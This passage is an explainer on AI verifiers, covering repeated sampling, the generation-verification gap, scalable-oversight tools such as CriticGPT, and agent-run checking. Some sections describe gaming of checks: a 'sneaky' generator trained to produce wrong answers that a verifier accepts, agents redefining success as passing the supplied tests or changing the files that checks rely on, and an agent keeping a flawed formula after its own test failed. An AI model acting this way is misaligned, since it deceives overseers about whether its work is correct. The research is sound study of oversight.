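Running more than 30 verifiers on every candidate takes a lot of computing power, so the Weaver researchers trained a model with 400 million weights to predict the combined score. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the computing power for verification by up to 99.97%. However, they trained and tested it on questions from the same benchmarks, and Lee and colleagues warn that such a fixed model may do worse on unfamiliar questions.

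### Checkers that accept no wrong answers

If the false-accept rate is zero, the precision ceiling is 100%, and rejecting correct answers only increases the number of attempts needed. Suppose a generator is right once in 100 attempts, and a verifier accepts half of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. Within 1,000 attempts, the system returns a correct answer 99.3% of the time. If the verifier also accepted 1% of wrong answers, the ceiling would be 34%.

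Proof checkers such as Lean come closest to this ideal, but not every mathematical proof is available in the formal language they require. Even if a checker rejects every error, extra attempts could still fail if it also rejects every correct solution to a problem, for example by running out of time. Stroebl and colleagues raised this possibility but did not know whether it happens in practice.

Iyengar found that the public unit tests for competition programs accepted no wrong programs on most tasks but accepted many on a few. Writing more tests for those few tasks would therefore do more to raise the limit on what repeated sampling can achieve than adding tests for every task.

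### Measuring a system's limit

To estimate a system's limit, a developer needs a sample of problems like those the system will face, several attempts at each from the current generator, and correct labels for the answers. The labels must come from a stricter source than the verifier. If Stroebl and colleagues had used the original tests both to select programs and to grade them, every accepted program would have counted as correct.

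The developer can calculate *p*, *t* and *f* for each problem from the labels. Averages across problems can be misleading because judges' error rates vary with difficulty. For the GPQA questions with 64 candidates, using nine verdicts instead of one raised success by 4.8 points. The predicted gain was 10.0 points using average rates and 4.6 using rates for individual questions. If the system returns the top-scoring answer, the developer also has to measure precision among the highest-scoring answers, where there may be few examples.

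Confirming that a verifier has a low false-accept rate requires testing it on many wrong answers. If it rejects all of 100 wrong answers, its false-accept rate could still plausibly be 3%. At that rate, and with a true-accept rate of 90%, repeated sampling could reach at most 97% accuracy for a generator that is right half the time, but only 38% for one that is right on 2% of attempts.

Adding problems usually improves the estimate more than adding attempts at the same ones. Bay and Yearick use the survey-sampling formula here too, where ρ is now the correlation between attempts at the same problem. If ρ is 0.1, 1,000 attempts at one problem estimate average accuracy no more precisely than 10 independent attempts at different problems.

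A single success rate also doesn't show how performance changes with the number of attempts. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) therefore sets out to measure the whole curve, and uses a pilot run to decide how to divide the sampling budget. If a system can decline to answer, the developer should plot wrong answers and refusals separately, since an extra attempt can turn a refusal into either a correct answer or a wrong one.

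These measurements no longer hold when the generator changes. Iyengar, who uses them to plan computing budgets, tried to predict the coverage of a pool of coding agents from a small sample of the oldest ones. Every forecasting method badly underestimated the coverage because the later agents were much stronger.

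## Whether checking stays easier than producing as models and tasks get harder

The case for putting verifiers first assumes that judging work is easier than doing it. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that people are much worse at judging than this suggests. He expects that if he thoroughly researched an object in his house, such as his keyboard or refrigerator, he would find defects that make his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He did not notice them when he bought it because he did not know what to look for. Most buyers don't know either, so the manufacturer has little reason to fix the defects.

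Wentworth expects the same to happen when people delegate alignment research to AI systems. He thinks people don't fully understand what they want or which details matter, so they will accept work with important flaws. He attributes the opposing view, that people can generally verify solutions easily, to Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher. Wentworth grants that delegating alignment work to AI would be sensible if that view were right.

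The usual reply is that checking only has to be easier than producing, not easy. A buyer who overlooks a refrigerator's defects would still find it far harder to build a better refrigerator than to check this one. One commenter on Wentworth's post adds that buyers have little time for each purchase and that relying on other people's work is much of what makes civilisation possible.

The reply gives a good reason to delegate work, but it doesn't show that the work will be good enough. A household can live with a mediocre refrigerator, but if a safety method has a flaw that nobody notices, it matters little that reviewing the method was easier than inventing it would have been.

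Other comments on the post question the comparison itself. Someone who writes a program can stick to techniques they understand, while a reviewer has to deal with whatever techniques the author chose. The wedding planners' seating problem is quick to check only because they have a list of 40 pairs to keep apart. Nobody can write such a list for "the refrigerator that suits me best in the long run", so the mathematical contrast between finding and checking solutions doesn't apply there.

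### Cost, accuracy and persistence

"Verification is easier than generation" can mean several things:

- **Cost:** checking an answer takes less time or computing power than producing it.
- **Accuracy:** a model or person judges answers correctly more often than they produce correct ones.
- **Persistence:** whatever advantage checking has today will remain as models improve and tasks get harder.

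One of these claims can be true while another is false. Skimming a contract takes less time than drafting it, but a skim may miss an important clause. A slow and expensive check may still be worthwhile if it finds errors that the author could not find. Neither example is evidence of whether checking will stay easier than producing as models improve.

### Defining and measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the slogan into a measurable quantity. Let J(G) be the average quality of generator G's answers, such as the share that are correct. Verifier V scores the answers, and a rule converts the scores into weights, for instance 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The generation-verification gap is the improvement from applying those weights:

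gap(G, V) = J(G weighted by V) − J(G)

In the paper's example, Weng earns $12 an hour and babysits for 50 minutes. A model calculates her pay five times, getting the correct $10 three times, $6 once and $8 once. The verifier accepts two of the correct answers and the $8 answer, which includes an invented bonus. Accuracy rises from 60% across all five answers to 66.7% among the three accepted, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

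For a verifier that accepts or rejects, the gap on a single problem is the precision ceiling minus the accuracy of one attempt. With the symbols used for repeated sampling, where *s* is the share of answers accepted, it equals

*p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*)/*s*

The gap is therefore positive whenever the verifier accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, which is a weak requirement. In the babysitting example, three of the verifier's five verdicts are right, so the verifier is no more accurate than the generator. A positive gap shows that checking adds information, but not that the verifier is more accurate than the generator.

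Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each problem by the largest improvement possible. In the example, the improvement is 6.7 out of a possible 40 points, so the relative gap is 16.7%. A generator that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so the plain gap would be small even with an excellent verifier.

Song and colleagues measured the absolute and relative gaps in families of Qwen, Llama and Yi models. Each model generated 128 answers to each problem and then judged them. These were base models, trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or reason at length. On school arithmetic and competition mathematics, the smallest models gained nothing from judging their own answers. With some methods of checking, such as writing out reasoning before giving a score from 1 to 10, the relative gap rose steadily with the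 computing power used for pretraining. They conjecture that it rises in proportion to the logarithm of that computing power. The absolute gap showed no such trend.

A rising relative gap is weaker evidence than it seems that checking stays easier than producing. For a single problem, the relative gap is *p*(*t* − *f*)/*s*, where *p* is the generator's accuracy, *t* and *f* are the rates at which the verifier accepts correct and wrong answers, and *s* is the share of all answers it accepts. This increases with the generator's accuracy even if the verifier stays the same. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 30% of the time, the relative gap is 71%. If the generator improves to 90% and the verifier's false-accept rate doubles to 20%, the relative gap rises to 76%, even though the verifier has become worse at telling correct answers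 from wrong ones.

Song and colleagues also paired generators and verifiers of different sizes. The table gives the gap in percentage points for Qwen-2 models on school arithmetic, with sizes in billions of weights.

| Generator | Verifier 0.5 | Verifier 1.5 | Verifier 7 | Verifier 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 2.36 | 5.06 | 21.60 |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | 2.78 | 3.79 | 15.14 |
| 7 | −1.35 | 1.55 | 1.97 | 5.30 |
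| 72 | −3.09 | 0.67 | 1.04 | 2.28 |

Filtering answers with a verifier helps more when the verifier is larger and less when the generator is larger. When the smallest model filtered the largest model's answers, accuracy fell. When models filtered their own answers, the gain was 0.64 points for the smallest model and 2.78, 1.97 and 2.28 points for successively larger ones. These figures suggest that if developers enlarge generators and verifiers together, the benefit will stay modest, neither disappearing nor growing much.

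### Tasks where the gap disappears

Song and colleagues found almost no gap between checking and producing on 3,610 factual questions. The Qwen-2 models answered between 6.5% and 41.5% of them correctly, but filtering their own answers never raised accuracy by as much as one percentage point. A model that doesn't know who won an election also lacks the knowledge to check a proposed winner.

Sudoku should be the opposite case, because anyone who knows the rules can check a completed grid quickly. On puzzles with a 4-by-4 grid, the largest Qwen-2 model solved 8.8% in one attempt, and filtering added 17 points. The gain was close to zero for the three smaller Qwen-2 models, which apparently could not carry out this simple check reliably. Song and colleagues suggest that the models had seen plenty of marked mathematics in training but few checked Sudoku grids.

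The gap also shrinks when a model trains on its own accepted answers. Song and colleagues repeated this cycle with models of several sizes, and the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. The models' answers also became less varied, perhaps because the models rejected unusual correct answers and settled on common wrong ones. A model trained this way soon needs outside information to keep improving.

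### Judging one's own answers and other models' answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, extended this work to nine benchmarks and 37 models, including some trained to reason. Their measure, verifier gain, is the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the generator's accuracy. For a verifier that only accepts or rejects answers, this equals Song and colleagues' gap. To test whether verifier gain predicts real improvements, they ran 144 pairs of generators and verifiers, letting each generator retry up to ten times until the verifier accepted an answer. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more.

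In one study, gains from verification were smallest when models judged their own answers, larger when they judged answers from other models in their family, and largest when they judged answers from different families. As models became better at solving problems, they accepted more of the wrong answers produced by themselves or other models in their family, but slightly fewer of those from different families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers when the generator's solutions resembled their own in wording and content.

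This supports the worry about shared blind spots, but differences in model strength could also explain part of the result. When a strong model judges other families, the models it judges are often weaker, so their mistakes are easier to spot and their accuracy has more room to improve. To isolate the effect of shared blind spots, researchers would need to compare mistakes of equal difficulty from equally strong generators.

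The strongest families in the study, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. This seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that the relative gap rises with scale, but they tested older base models. Reasoning models often check their work while they solve a problem, so a second check by the same model finds little more. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

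The explanation is plausible, although the phrases show only that a model wrote about checking, not that the check caught anything. If it is correct, a small gap does not mean that checking has stopped being useful, because the generator now does some of the checking before it answers and the measurement counts that work as production. Training to reason also made the Qwen models better judges of other model families' answers, so their checking skill had not declined.

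Gains from verification were larger in mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than in science, social science and common knowledge, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Gains were also small for matrix multiplication, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product. There is a randomised shortcut, in which the verifier multiplies both sides by a random vector and compares the results, but a verifier that repeats the full multiplication doesn't benefit from it.

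### Long agent runs

An agent may run hundreds of commands before it finishes, and a verifier has to judge whether the result meets the request. In July 2026, Kwok and colleagues measured how often their verifier gave a successful run a higher score than a failed run at the same command-line task. Guessing would do so 50% of the time. A finer scoring scale raised the verifier's rate from 73.1% to 77.5%. Averaging 16 evaluations gave a similar gain, but each added evaluation helped less. Scoring requirements, output and error messages separately and then combining the scores reached 78.3%.

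Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a verifier to choose among five runs by the newer and more expensive GPT-5.5, raised the success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%, so the verifier achieved a little over a third of the possible gain. A generator stronger than its verifier therefore doesn't always lead to the losses that Song and colleagues found with a tiny verifier.

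One of Kwok and colleagues' cases resembles Wentworth's example of household goods. Two agents had to speed up a slow database query without changing its results. The successful agent waited five minutes for the original query to finish, then compared the two outputs. The other agent built a new database and never confirmed that the two queries returned the same results on the real one. The judge's output mentioned this difference but described it as minor. The judge gave the two runs the same score in 88 of 100 evaluations on a five-point scale. When it used the probabilities of all the scores on a finer scale, it ranked the successful run higher 77 times and the failed run higher 23 times.

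Finer scores can still be too close together to rank runs reliably. In November 2026, Sun and colleagues applied Kwok and colleagues' method, with a newer model as judge, to 180 runs of 36 tasks with both successful and failed attempts. A total of 139 scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. For 14 of the 36 tasks, the two highest scores differed by less than 0.02, so a small change in wording could alter which run was chosen.

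Sun and colleagues' own verifier instead collects evidence for each claim and tries to limit the agent's influence. One component lists what the task requires without access to the agent's account, so that the agent cannot redefine success as "the supplied tests pass". A critic looks for requirements that are missing or too strict. Other components run checks on the files the agent delivered and review whether each check was sound. An ordinary program then combines the results into a verdict.

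With the same underlying model, this verifier chose a successful run for 30 of the 36 tasks, compared with 24 for the scoring method. The best published version of the scoring method, which used a different model, chose correctly for about 28, so the verifier's advantage over it is small.

The evidence also helped agents while they worked. The table shows how many tasks the same agent completed with and without the verifier. FrontierMath contains very difficult mathematics problems, and CyberGym tests whether agents can find inputs that crash vulnerable software.

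| Benchmark | Tasks | Without verifier | With verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Terminal-Bench | 87 | 63 | 73 |
| CyberGym, selected tasks | 50 | 37 | 45 |

On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct value by only about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The verifier showed by mathematical argument that the answer was wrong, and the agent corrected it.

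Checking helped here, but attaching the verifier made runs take about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues did not give the unaided agent the same extra time, and they ran each task only once per condition. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 16 tasks only with the verifier and six only without it, so some of the differences are probably due to chance.

Gathering evidence did not prevent the verifier from choosing wrongly on six tasks. In two, it accepted a failed run because its checks relied on files the agent had changed. In two more, it read a requirement too literally and rejected the only successful run. In the last two, the sandbox could not run the decisive check. The verifier's certificate is not a proof, because language models still interpret the task and judge the evidence.

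The verifier also found a flaw that the benchmark had missed. An agent had to write a fast program that finds a matrix's dominant eigenvector, a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. For 2-by-2 matrices, the agent used a formula that subtracts one number from another. If the matrix's entries differ enormously in size, the two numbers can round to the same value, and the program returns a wrong vector. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one that exposed this. The benchmark's correctness tests used only one ordinary random matrix of each size, and its speed test discarded the answers unchecked. Few users would encounter such a matrix, but the program broke the task's written condition. The agent had also kept the formula after one of its own tests failed.

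### Research proposals

A checker can't open files or run tests to verify a research proposal, and years may pass before anyone knows whether the idea was good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a benchmark published in August, tests whether models can at least predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers judged the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, two researchers comparing the same two proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time, close to chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68% among judgements that researchers still held with strong confidence.

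Baig and colleagues then kept only confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with the recorded preference on these pairs 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most of the others were close to 50%. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the benchmark can't reliably rank the models.

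Some of the models' errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Removing the question improved their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals addressed the same question. Only Fable 5 improved consistently with more reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 48% at its lowest effort to 60% at its highest.

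A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the researchers and the models. The researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models used few tokens and could not search the web. More time might improve both sides' judgments, but the benchmark would still measure agreement with experts, so a model could lose points by spotting a problem that the researchers had missed.

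Models do better when a proposal contains a definite error. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) reconstructed experiment proposals from published machine-learning papers, then slightly altered a copy of each to introduce a flaw in its method. Claude Opus 5 identified the sound version with 77.9% accuracy across 1,858 pairs. Models tended to prefer a flawed design when it looked more specific, transparent or conventional. Human checkers judged about 86% of a sample of pairs to be valid, so some of the models' apparent errors may come from invalid pairs.

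Models write weak research proposals as well as judging them poorly, so their poor judgement doesn't show that checking proposals is harder than writing them. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 proposals from literature available in 2025, then compared them with papers from 2026. The models took up many of the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. When experts judged proposals without knowing who had written them, the AI proposals came closest to the published work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. A verifier that favours designs which look specific and conventional could therefore overrate AI proposals.

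Research with measurable results is very different. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI agents had developed methods to reduce ten well-defined alignment failures in language models. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents could test ideas on a benchmark, so they did not need to recognise good ones in advance.

### Formal proofs

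Formal proof is the strongest case for checking. A mathematician or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from fixed rules. As long as the kernel is correct, its verdict is reliable even if the proof is thousands of pages long or comes from an untrusted model, so the check doesn't become less reliable as generators get stronger.

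In an example from November 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis obtained with Claude. The hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Mathematicians define this function by the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … and extend it to nearly all complex numbers *s*.

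Lean's kernel checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. Suppose someone defined the zeta function by its infinite sum and considered only values of *s* with real part greater than 1, where the sum converges. The function has no zeros there, so the claim that all its zeros have real part 1/2 would be vacuously true. Lean would accept a short proof, but it would not settle the Riemann hypothesis. If the person instead forgot to exclude the trivial zeros, the statement would be false.

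For the Riemann hypothesis, this remaining check is manageable. The statement takes a few lines, mathematicians have long agreed on its meaning, and anyone can inspect the definitions it uses. The reviewer must also confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, but both checks together take far less work than reading the proof.

Software is a less favourable case. One comment on Wentworth's post describes a client who could ask a contractor for a formal proof that a large piece of code does what the client wants and has no security holes. Stating those requirements formally might take as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would distrust the proof's assumptions about how attackers behave. A proof that a refrigerator best serves someone's long-term values would be even harder to assess, because the buyer could not tell whether the assumptions described those values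 correctly. In such cases the hard part of checking is judging whether the formal statement and its assumptions are right, which the kernel can't do.

### Helping people to check

When people must judge work that no program can check, another model can point out possible flaws. An early example from OpenAI was CriticGPT, a model trained to write comments on code. In McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues' *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, partly on whether they identified the inserted bug. OpenAI used these ratings to train a reward model, which it then used to train CriticGPT.

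The contractors who reviewed ChatGPT's code reported a median of five years' Python experience and took about 50 minutes per answer. CriticGPT still caught far more of the inserted bugs than they did. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviews were shorter, and some reviewers did not know the software library involved. ChatGPT could write the code in seconds, so checking it by hand took much longer than producing it.

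CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist and complained about trivialities more often than people did. Longer critiques identified more real problems but contained more false claims. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone and made fewer false claims than the model alone. On inserted bugs, these teams were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone, so the person mainly removed false alarms.

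McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers, mostly not about code, that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second reviewer who read the critique found a serious flaw 24% of the time. Without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly poor ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, and reading a critique may sway a reviewer. Still, the results show that people had missed flaws they could recognise once the critic pointed them out, which is help that Wentworth's buyer does not have.

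Most of the programs were short. McAleese and colleagues also did not test whether better reviews led to a better generator. OpenAI's later code reviewer handles whole projects, but its recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code when it had less computing power.

Another approach trains the generator to write answers that are easier to check. OpenAI researchers tried this in 2024 with a prover-verifier game on school arithmetic. In the game, a small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A "helpful" generator is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" generator for wrong solutions that it accepts. The verifier then retrains on both kinds, and the cycle repeats. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at judging the helpful generator's solutions but less accurate at judging the sneaky generator's.

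The game takes several rounds of training, and it needs an answer key to decide which solutions deserve each reward. It gives some support to both sides of the dispute, because training can make honest work easier for people to check, but the same methods can also produce errors that people are less likely to notice. DeepSeek later kept the idea of improving the generator and verifier in turn for its proof models, but replaced the sneaky generator with a reward for admitting flaws.

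### A test of persistence

To test whether checking stays easier than producing, researchers would need a series of increasingly strong generators, each working on tasks at the limit of its ability. They could choose tasks that each generator completes correctly half the time. The tasks would then get harder with each stronger generator, and the relative gap would not rise automatically because of higher generator accuracy.

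For each generator, researchers would test its own verdicts, those of an equally strong model from another family, and those of people with and without a critic's help. The budget for each check would be a fixed fraction of the cost of producing the work, such as a tenth in one condition and the full amount in another. A control condition would spend the same amount on more work by the generator, because an improvement might otherwise come from the extra computing power and not from checking.

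Suppose a generator is right half the time, and the first verifier accepts 90% of its correct work and 10% of its wrong work. Then 90% of the accepted work is correct, 40 points above the generator's own accuracy. If later verifiers keep the same acceptance rates and use the same compute relative to the generator, the gap stays at 40 points and checking keeps its advantage over producing. If they still accept 90% of correct work but accept 30% and then 50% of wrong work, the gap falls to 25 and then 14 points.

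The hardest part would be labelling the work. If expert reviewers supplied the labels, they would mark work as correct when it had a flaw nobody thought to look for, and the test would miss the errors that worry Wentworth. Researchers could plant some flaws without telling the reviewers what kinds to expect, but only flaws they could imagine. The rest of the labels would have to come from later events, such as a program failing in use or an experiment that other scientists can't repeat. The test could therefore begin with software, where many hidden flaws eventually cause visible failures, though waiting for failures may be unacceptable in alignment research.

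## Whether to spend on verifiers or on generators

Even when checking an answer is easier than producing one, a developer has to decide how much to spend on checking. The same money could pay for a larger generator, a larger verifier, more candidates per problem or more checks per candidate. Researchers have compared these options since 2021 and reached conflicting conclusions, partly because they counted different costs.

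### Larger verifiers or larger generators

Cobbe and colleagues turned to verifiers in 2021 because making generators larger looked impractical. They had fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on 7,500 school arithmetic problems. Extrapolating from the results, they roughly estimated that a generator alone would need 10^16 weights to solve 80% of the test problems, about 57,000 times as many as their largest model had.

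Their alternative took three steps:

1. Fine-tune a generator on the training problems, but only for two passes. With longer training its answers became too alike, and 100 attempts included a correct one less often.
2. Draw 100 solutions to each training problem and label each one by its final answer. This gives about 750,000 labelled solutions without any human grading.
3. Train a second model on these labels to predict the probability that a solution is correct.

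On a new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. A generator and verifier with 6 billion weights each slightly outperformed a 175-billion-weight generator that answered once. Adding the verifier therefore improved performance about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

That figure compares model sizes, not the compute needed to run them. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so writing 100 solutions with one small model and reading them with another takes about seven times as much compute as one answer from the large model. With the same compute as that one answer, the small pair could write and read only about 14 solutions, though it would still take much less compute to train. The verifier also brought no benefit when there were few training problems, probably because it learned to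 recognise particular answers rather than sound reasoning.

Cobbe and colleagues then varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Small verifiers were still surprisingly effective, which suggested that they relied on coarse signs of a good solution rather than checking it thoroughly. Relying on such signs would also help explain the overoptimisation described earlier, in which accuracy fell beyond about 400 candidates.

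Two years later, *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) studied much smaller models and reached the opposite conclusion about size. The team spent about $3,600 to have GPT-3.5 write 12.3 million arithmetic problems with solutions in Python. They trained generators on these and saved the real problems, with their answer key, for training verifiers. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved when a verifier chose among 48 candidate solutions.

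| Verifier's weights | Generator with 125 million | Generator with 350 million | Generator with 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 68.9 | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| 350 million | 67.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 76.1 | 79.2 | 81.5 |

Liu and colleagues report that enlarging the verifier gained 7.2 points, while enlarging the generator gained 5.1, but these figures come from different comparisons. The 7.2 points are the rise from 68.9% to 76.1% in the first column of the table. The 5.1 points are the rise from 63.1% to 68.2% for generators that answer once, without a verifier. The case for the verifier is stronger within the table, where enlarging it gains 7.2 points with the smallest generator and 9.8 with the largest, while enlarging the generator gains 2.8 points with the smallest verifier and 5.4 with the largest.

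Several differences between the studies could explain the reversal. Cobbe and colleagues trained their generators on only 7,500 problems, so a larger model's broader knowledge probably mattered a lot. In *TinyGSM*, millions of examples had already brought the smallest generator to 63.1%, so a larger one had less room to improve. The *TinyGSM* generators also imitated GPT-3.5, which solved 77.4% of the test problems, whereas the verifiers learned from correct answers. Python did the arithmetic in *TinyGSM*, and even the largest model there was smaller than the 6-billion-weight models of 2021. Neither study tested these explanations separately.

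*TinyGSM* also compares a single generator with a generator and verifier of nearly equal total size. The single generator, with 2.7 billion weights, solved 74.3% of the problems, while the pair, with 1.3 billion weights each, solved 81.5%. But the pair wrote and scored 48 candidates per problem, which takes about 46 times as much compute. Training the verifier on answers from three stages of the generator's development, instead of one, raised the pair's accuracy from 78.9% to 81.5% without making either model larger.

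### The price of written critiques

Generative verifiers use even more compute when deployed because they write out their reasoning, often many times for each candidate. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported that using them to choose among candidates from a fixed generator raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4% on school arithmetic and from 28% to 44.6% on competition mathematics. On two artificial tasks, sorting words and joining their last letters, accuracy rose from 5% to 45.3%.

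An ordinary reward model would have provided much of the generative verifier's improvement over a single answer. On university-level abstract algebra questions, the generator was right 37.9% of the time with one attempt, 50.0% when a reward model chose among 32 candidates, and 53.5% when a generative verifier chose. On elementary mathematics, the figures were 80.1%, 90.6% and 91.1%. A reward model scores each candidate in one pass, while the generative verifier generated 32 critiques of each.

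Zhang and colleagues also found that on competition problems, their verifier needed five candidate solutions to match the reward model's result with 32. But at 32 critiques per solution, those five required 160 critiques.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, included the critiques in the bill. If the same model writes *S* solutions and *V* critiques of each, and a critique is λ times as long as a solution, the cost is

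*S*(1 + λ*V*)

where one unit is the cost of writing one solution. Their fine-tuned verifier had λ = 2, because it went through each solution step by step and its critiques could be twice as long. Four solutions with eight critiques each therefore cost 4 × (1 + 16) = 68 units. For the same price, a developer could draw 68 solutions and take a majority vote, which has no verifier to pay for.

Majority voting did better than a generative verifier at small compute budgets in every test. On competition problems, Llama 3.1 8B with a generative verifier needed eight times as much compute to match the best result from voting, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. The pattern held for other models and problems.

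| Generator and problems | Verifier | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | fine-tuned | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | fine-tuned | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | fine-tuned | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | prompted | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | prompted | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

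The gains are uncertain because the test sets were small. The MATH sample had 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is at most about five problems. The differences in compute are far too large to be due to chance.

Critiques became a better use of compute than additional solutions only after voting stopped improving, at about 128 solutions. They helped most on hard problems, where the relative improvement reached 30%, presumably because the most common answer to a hard problem is often wrong. The quality of the critiques also mattered, as the fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than a prompted one to reach the same accuracy.

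Singhi and colleagues estimated how developers who use critiques should divide a growing compute budget *C*. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to *C*^0.57, and the best number of critiques per solution in proportion to *C*^0.39. With ten times the budget, a developer should therefore generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

These results apply to tasks where voting works, which excludes essays and most programs. They also depend on solutions being short. The solution to a school or competition problem takes a page at most, and a careful critique can easily be longer. But an agent may spend hours writing code, and OpenAI's reviewer found a large share of serious problems with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. If a critique is a tenth as long as the work, it adds 10% to the compute. Using a verifier with a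 tenth of the generator's weights also cuts the compute for each critique to a tenth.

### How often to check

A developer can also save compute by calling the verifier less often. In beam search, the generator extends several partial solutions at once and a verifier discards the weakest after each step. Best-of-N checks only finished solutions. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested the range between these two methods by checking after every step, every second step and so on.

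Many of the usual checks were redundant, since a verifier's score often changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps. With a strong mathematics generator and a small verifier, checking every third step reached about 88% accuracy on competition problems. Checking every step took four times as much compute and was slightly less accurate. But a weaker generator, not specially trained for mathematics, did best on these problems with a check after every step, probably because it goes wrong sooner and needs more guidance.

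Checking less often frees compute that can be used to run a better verifier. At high compute budgets, a 7-billion-weight verifier that checked every second step outperformed a 1.5-billion-weight verifier that checked every step. Using the saved compute for a larger verifier worked better than using it to generate more alternative continuations. At low budgets, the larger verifier was not worthwhile because it left too little compute for generating solutions. The strategies that adjusted how often the verifier checked were up to 3.1% more accurate than beam search and used over 52% less compute.

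### Where a stronger verifier adds little

A better verifier is worth buying only if it makes different decisions from the one it replaces. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as verifiers, and found three situations in which the choice hardly mattered:

- **Very easy problems.** Both verifiers recognised correct answers, and few answers were wrong to begin with.
- **Very hard problems.** Verifiers often seemed to solve the problem themselves and compare answers. When their own answer was wrong, they rejected correct solutions. In mathematics, the average of the two rates, correct answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, levelled off at about 65% however capable the verifier was.
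- **Answers from strong generators.** Both verifiers missed most of the errors. A strong generator that overlooks a case early on tends to carry the mistake through consistently, while a weak one often contradicts itself and gives the verifier something to notice.

GPT-4o's advantage over weaker verifiers was largest with weak and medium generators on problems of medium difficulty. This is discouraging for a developer with a frontier generator, because a stronger verifier helped least where the generator's errors were hardest to find. However, these experiments used general models from 2024 and 2025 that were not trained as verifiers, and most were too small to count as frontier models even then, so the results don't show that specialised training or tools would fail.

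The same results can justify using a cheaper generator. On mathematics problems that the tested models solved 70% to 80% of the time, the 27-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 led the 9-billion-weight version by 10.3 points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead fell to 2.5 points. A developer who already pays for a strong verifier could therefore use a generator a third of the size with little loss on such problems. The comparison leaves out the verifier's fee, so it doesn't show whether the small generator with GPT-4o is cheaper than the large one alone.

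### An exchange rate between the two

The precision ceiling, derived earlier for repeated sampling, puts improvements to generators and verifiers on one scale. Let *p* again be the generator's accuracy, *t* the verifier's true-accept rate and *f* its false-accept rate. The odds that an accepted answer is correct are

(*p*/(1 − *p*)) × (*t*/*f*)

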